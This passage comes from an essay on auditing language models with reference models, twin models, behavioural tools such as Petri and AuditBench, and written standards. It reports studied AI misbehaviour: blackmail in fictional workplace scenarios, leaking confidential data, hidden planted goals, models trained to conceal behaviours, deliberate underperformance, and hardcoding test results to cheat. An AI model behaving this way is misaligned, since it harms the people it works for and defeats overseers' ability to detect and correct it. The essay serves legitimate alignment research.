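The censorship result is striking because the training data contained almost nothing about China. A classifier flagged four of the 20,000 examples, and the student's 35% is the rate after removing them. Conmy says early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible. Dropping the 844 role-play prompts did not change the blackmail rate either, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 8.7%.

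A third trait, expressing distress after being told repeatedly that an answer is wrong, passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model in a much milder form. The same Qwen base model learned no blackmail from Gemma 4, so some traits don't transfer at all.

Given these results, a model's family name is a poor guide to which dispositions it lacks. A Llama model fine-tuned on Qwen's answers may deny the same facts as Qwen, even though Llama looks like a safe reference for revealing Qwen's Chinese censorship. The fully open Olmo 3 has an American developer, but it isn't an independent reference for Chinese models because its SFT answers came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1. Conmy found that Qwen3.5-9B's own base model already had a good deal of the censorship, so it is no better as a reference.

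Subliminal learning is a separate route by which models can come to share traits, and it is how a Qwen model acquired its preference for cats from strings of numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that it can also pass on broad misalignment. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, subliminal learning happens only when teacher and student share a base model, so it probably doesn't explain transfer between families. Successive releases built on the same base model could share traits by either route, so an earlier release is especially likely to have the target's traits.

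### Similar text and similar answers

Models may also resemble each other even if neither learned from the other. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many developers train on the same web data, such as Common Crawl, and use similar designs, training objectives and fine-tuning methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different families often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It suggests shared data and contamination with AI-written text as possible causes, but can't confirm either one, because developers keep the details private.

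The size of the effect is disputed. In one example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time produced just two main clusters of answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalysed the data and argues that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The original study had no human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well repeat themselves too. For auditors, similar answers to a question that leaves little room for variation are therefore weak evidence that two models would behave alike elsewhere.

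### When every reference shows the behaviour

An auditor studying blackmail could easily run out of suitable reference models. In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learns from company emails that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Comparing the two models would therefore show no difference in their blackmail rates, although they come from different companies and presumably have different pretraining data.

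The study still found the behaviour without a reference model, by counting how often each model broke the rule that an AI agent shouldn't blackmail anyone. When every available model breaks a rule, the rule has to serve as the reference. But somebody has to think of the rule first and build a scenario that tests it, which is the work that diffing was supposed to save.

Some newer models do have low rates. In Conmy's version of the scenario, Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs and Qwen3.5-9B in about 2%, so Gemma 4 would stand out against either. But a low rate is only useful if it has the right cause. Blackmail takes two steps:

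P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmails, given that it notices).

Google DeepMind found that Olmo 3 almost never blackmails after SFT, but also that it almost never notices that it could. Suppose a target notices the opportunity 90% of the time and takes it in 80% of those cases, so it blackmails 72% of the time. A weaker reference that notices the opportunity 2% of the time, and also takes it in 80% of those cases, would blackmail 1.6% of the time. The diff would list blackmail as new in the target, even though only the ability to spot the opportunity has changed. A better reference notices the opportunity and doesn't take it, so auditors should compare how often each model blackmails when it notices the opportunity, as well as the overall rates.

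Using several references can help, because a disposition stays hidden only if all of them share it. If each of three references had a 50% chance of sharing the disposition, independently of the others, the chance that all three did would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if all three had learned from the same teacher model, they would tend to have the disposition or lack it together, and the chance could stay close to 50%. Before adding a second reference, an auditor should find out which models generated that reference's training data.

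## Purpose-built references and audits without a reference

When no existing model is a suitable reference, an auditor can train one. A reference should lack the disposition being audited and otherwise differ from the target as little as possible. Existing models rarely meet both conditions, because the models closest to the target are also the most likely to share the disposition.

A reference without the disposition gives a low *r* in the earlier formula, and a close match should give a high *s*, because fewer irrelevant differences obscure the relevant ones. With *r* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.95, a clean diff would lower a 20% suspicion to about 2%.

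### Swapping training data between Gemini and Olmo

In June 2026, Google DeepMind built references of this kind to find out where three of Gemini's traits came from. The first was blackmail in a contrived scenario. The second was date confusion, which the team measured by asking the model for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counting how often its output expressed doubt about the year. The third was negative emotion, which a language model rated from 0 to 10 after the team repeatedly told Gemini it was wrong.

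The method, post-training diffing, compares two training pipelines. Each pipeline consists of a base model, a set of SFT prompts and the responses that the model learns to imitate. The two pipelines should differ in all three parts, and only the first should produce a model with the traits. Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3 qualified, since Gemini had the traits after SFT and Olmo did not. The team then replaced parts of Gemini's pipeline with parts of Olmo's:

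| Base model | Prompts | Responses | What it means if the trait remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo's | Olmo's | Pretraining fixed the trait, or neither pipeline's SFT data settles how to behave on the test |
| Gemini | Olmo's | Gemini's | The trait doesn't depend on Gemini's own prompts |
| Gemini | Olmo's | Some of each | The Gemini responses in the mixture are enough to cause the trait |

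If a trait disappears in the first experiment and remains in the second, the responses must be the cause, because nothing else changed. The team did not try Gemini's prompts with other models' responses.

For the first two experiments, the researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of responses. One set was Olmo's original data. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

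Blackmail and date confusion remained after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on Olmo's. The results with Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to Olmo's data. Negative emotion, however, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and which model wrote the responses made little difference. Gemini's prompts may leave the behaviour unsettled, or may draw out frustrated responses that the model then imitates. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

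### Replacing responses and dropping prompts

The team next looked for the particular responses that carried each trait. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, it selected the 540 for which either response involved role-play. Both traits then followed the same pattern:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
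|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing the responses to 5–7% of the prompts was enough to remove a trait, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because a model with no examples about dates generalises from the rest of Gemini's responses, whereas a model trained on Olmo's replacements learns a different way to behave. Conmy's experiments with Gemma and Nemotron, described earlier, gave the same result for blackmail.

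The source of the blackmail is less clear than it appears from the table, because almost every swap the team tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Google DeepMind interprets the blackmail as a result of Gemini's tendency to role-play. The effect of those 89 prompts counts against this interpretation, unless many of them also involve role-play. Date confusion, by contrast, changed strongly only when the team swapped responses to prompts that mention dates.

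As noted earlier, Olmo may be too weak to notice the opportunity for blackmail. This matters less because Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data is the more informative reference. That model noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions of Gemini, and when it did notice, it was the least likely of them to blackmail.

### A twin made by filtering

An auditor who suspects some of the training data might remove it and train a second model on the rest to use as the reference. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. Some steps in the records were harmful, such as slowing down another program to free up the processor. A second copy of the model was trained on the same records with the harmful steps removed, and a third on harmless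 records that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from scratch for the same tasks. Dixit then tested how often each model leaked confidential information in one of Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios.

The model trained on the harmful records leaked in 24.9% of runs. Treating it as the target gives a different result with each reference:

| Reference | Reference's leak rate | Difference from the target |
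|---|---|---|
| Llama before this fine-tuning | 4.6% | 20.3 points |
| Trained on a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% | 17.6 points |
| Trained on records written as harmless | 15.5% | 9.4 points |
| Trained on records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% | 0.3 points |

The filtered twin is nearly useless for exposing the leaking, because it leaks about as often as the target. It still looks like the best match, since its data differ from the target's only in the suspect steps. The 0.3-point difference between the two correctly shows that the harmful steps contributed very little, but an auditor could easily misread it as a sign that the dataset is safe.

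Dixit suggests that the instruction to write harmful records affected the whole of each record. If so, a control has to change the teacher, not just the worst of its output. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes such a control, in which a second teacher generates data in exactly the same way but was never given the trait. Dixit's results come from one scenario with a single prompt, and blackmail stayed below 3% in every model, so the leak rates may not hold in other tests.

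Twin models can also differ by chance. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), removing one of 1,200 training examples raised a student model's score for the teacher's trait from 8.8% to 27.8%, which the researchers attribute to random variation between training runs. A single pair of twins could therefore show a 19-point difference unrelated to the suspected ingredient, so an auditor needs several separately trained copies of each.

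### Twins with altered pretraining

None of these references can show what pretraining contributed, because every twin starts from the target's own base model or a later version of it. Finding out what pretraining contributed requires pretraining a second model on different text.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made this practical in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) by inventing a tiny artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of coded items, and each task is to return some of them. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last item or the first, and the researchers labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". Neither answer is harmful, so the experiment tests how a habit spreads, not harm.

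Four small models were pretrained on data in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples had misaligned answers. All four then learned to give aligned answers, and a few steps of fine-tuning taught them to give misaligned ones on a single task and topic. On the hardest task, the rate of misaligned answers outside the trained task and topic rose from about 7% in the 32.5% model to about 15% in the 100% model. Better learning of the misaligned answer could explain part of this rise, but the rate also rose as a share of the rate on the trained task and topic, from 20% to 37%.

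On the easiest task, the habit spread about equally in all four models, at 15–18%, so a diff between them would find almost nothing. The study also has no model pretrained without misaligned answers. Even its best reference was trained on plenty of them, so the study can measure only the effect of adding more.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did the same with real text, pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in what it said about AI. Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic training documents about situations similar to those in the main questions, and held back a second set of questions to check whether the effects generalised.

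| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of any disposition. Text about well-behaved AIs had a clearer effect, moving the model's rate far from 50%. As in the Gemini experiments, adding counterexamples worked better than removing the suspect material.

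The model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs is a poor reference for the ordinary model, particularly on the held-out questions, where both scored 40%. On the same questions, the scores of the ordinary model and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs differ by 34 points.

Post-training can also change the differences between base models. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, then tested them on the main questions with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with added text on well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. But the model with added text on misaligned AIs, which had done worse than the ordinary model before post-training, now chose it less often. An auditor should therefore put the twins through the target's post-training before comparing them.

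*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that all four of these matched models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, including the one that had started with the best scores. This shared susceptibility doesn't seem to come from any of the text that Tice and colleagues varied.

### Cost, and dispositions nobody has named

Each of these pretraining runs took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processor-hours, and the team couldn't afford to repeat them with different random seeds. The Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion weights took up to 1.16 million processor-hours, going by the figures given earlier. A twin of a leading commercial model would cost far more, and only its developer could build it.

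Tice and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute. Instead of pretraining from scratch, they trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such documents throughout. If compute scales with the amount of text, the extra training would take around 40 processor-hours. The resulting reference mostly lacks the disposition. But because the method works by adding documents, comparing this reference with the ordinary model won't show which web text the disposition came from.

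The harder problem is that the design rule seems to work only if the auditor already knows the disposition, because nobody can check that a reference lacks a disposition nobody has identified. For known traits such as blackmail, a diff against a twin helps explain the trait but isn't needed to discover it.

One way around this is to leave out a source of training data instead of a disposition. When Google DeepMind replaced Gemini's responses with Olmo's, the new model lost two traits that the team was measuring, and it may have lost others that nobody had thought of. An auditor could run a diffing agent or a crosscoder on the two versions and examine whatever differences it finds. The team did not report doing this, but its models would suit it well.

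The replacement source will have dispositions of its own. If Gemini and Kimi both flatter users, a student of either may do the same, and a diff between the two students would not show the flattery.

### Which references can reveal which origins

A disposition could come from web text, from the teacher model that wrote the SFT responses, from the choice of SFT prompts or from reinforcement learning. The table shows whether a diff against each of five possible references can reveal a disposition from each origin. These entries hold if the disposition has a single origin and each twin otherwise goes through the same training as the target.

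| Reference | Web text | Teacher model | SFT prompts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's base model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The target's SFT checkpoint | No | No | No | Yes |
| A model from another family | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A twin trained on another teacher's responses | No | Yes | No | No |
| A twin pretrained without the suspect text | Yes | No | No | No |

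The table omits earlier releases because their entries would depend on what the developer changed between releases. A model from another family is marked "perhaps" throughout its row because it may share web text, prompts or a teacher with the target, or may have had similar rewards in reinforcement learning.

No single reference is certain to cover all four origins. The smallest set that does is the base model and the pretraining twin. The base model covers everything added after pretraining, and only the twin is certain to cover web text, provided the right text was left out of its training data. If nobody knows which text to suspect, a model from another family is the better second reference, and it already exists.

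Finding where a disposition came from takes more references than revealing it. With only the base model and the pretraining twin, a disposition from the teacher looks the same as one from the prompts or from reinforcement learning. Adding the SFT checkpoint distinguishes reinforcement learning from the other two, and adding the twin with another teacher distinguishes the teacher from the prompts. With all four references, each origin produces a different pattern of which diffs show the disposition and which don't.

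The Gemini results illustrate two of the columns. Date confusion depended on the teacher, so comparing twins with different teachers revealed it. Negative emotion depended at least partly on the prompts, and the twins with different teachers had similar scores. Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only Gemini with the production models, described earlier, illustrates the last column. It suggests that reinforcement learning contributed little to the safety properties the team tested.

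### Auditing one model by its behaviour

An auditor can also compare the target's behaviour with a rule instead of a second model. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates much of this work. A researcher writes short instructions describing situations to explore, and an auditing agent turns each into a conversation with the target. The agent can invent tools, fake their results, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts. In 2026, Anthropic used Petri to search simulated workplaces and other settings where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm.

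The rules can come from the developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models. *SpecEval* (2025) turned such documents into test cases and used language models to judge the answers. Anthropic's models followed their developer's standard most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%.

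Testing models against a standard can reveal problems that a diff between releases would miss. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own standard. In scenarios where models tended to disagree, all five broke the standard together 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. A diff between two models that broke it in the same way would not reveal the problem.

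### Searching for hidden behaviours

A model that hides a behaviour is harder to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to make 56 such models. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and then trained further not to admit it.

An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. None of the tools let the agent consult the original Llama for comparison.

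| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Many openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59% on the same benchmark, using an add-on trained to make a model describe what it has learned. Even with up to ten guesses at each behaviour, about two audits in five failed. Success also depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained. The average across tools was 22% for the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

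Searching one model's features has helped in some cases. The investigator's SAE tool lists the features that are most active on 50 general prompts. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where it used features about regulation and AI governance to choose its questions. But two of the tools that only generate varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE listed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

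Human auditors have done better at least once. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four teams found the concealed goal of a model trained to exploit errors in its reward. In a different exercise, auditors who could only chat with the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### What the two kinds of audit miss

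An audit of one model measures how often it does something, so the result doesn't shrink when other models do the same thing, as with the blackmail rates of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A diff is better at finding behaviour that isn't wrong in itself and that nobody would think to list, such as the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS.

A diff can also suggest what a rule should cover. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* looked for scenarios on which models disagreed, and many of these involved conflicts between the standard's principles.

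Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all 56 AuditBench models share Llama's existing quirks, but the benchmark's success rate counts only the planted behaviours. An agent that reported a real problem inherited from Llama would get no credit for it.

Later work on the benchmark relies on a reference more openly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B before testing its own auditing method on them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and exceed the original Qwen's rate by at least 20 percentage points. Seven passed. Comparing against Qwen is a sensible way to check that a planted behaviour took hold. But a model that flattered users on 90% of prompts would have failed the screening if Qwen already did so on 75%, even though the flattery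 would affect its users just as much.

### Is a written standard a reference?

An auditor who asks why the target did one thing rather than another can take the alternative from a standard instead of a reference model. The target's behavior is then compared with what the rules require, much as Schaffer would have courts compare a negligent lifeguard with a lawful one. Like a reference model, a standard can hide a disposition, because a flattering model passes if the rules permit flattery or don't mention it.

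Unlike a reference model, a written standard has no activations or weights to subtract, so it can only be compared with a model's behaviour. Its gaps come from what its writers overlooked, which has little to do with what a model picked up from Common Crawl or a teacher model. This makes it a valuable second check, since both checks miss a disposition only if the reference model shares it and the standard allows it.

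This independence is easy to lose, because another language model usually judges whether each answer follows the rules. *SpecEval*'s main score uses a developer's own model both to write the answers and to judge them. A model that favors flattering answers may write one and then approve it, so the audit can miss a disposition that the model and its judge share. Using judges from other developers should help, although three leading models agreed only moderately when they applied OpenAI's standard in the stress tests.

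The standard may not be fully independent either. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its authors, and Anthropic uses the document in training. A blind spot in an earlier Claude could have affected both the standard and the model trained to follow it.

Some audits also use a reference model without naming one. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's evaluations, describes an investigator that concentrates on 40 areas where the constitution prescribes different behaviour from that of a generic well-behaved model. Competent but unremarkable behaviour scores zero on a scale from −3 to +3. This is a good test of whether the constitution has any effect, but it directs attention away from the habits Claude shares with other well-behaved models.
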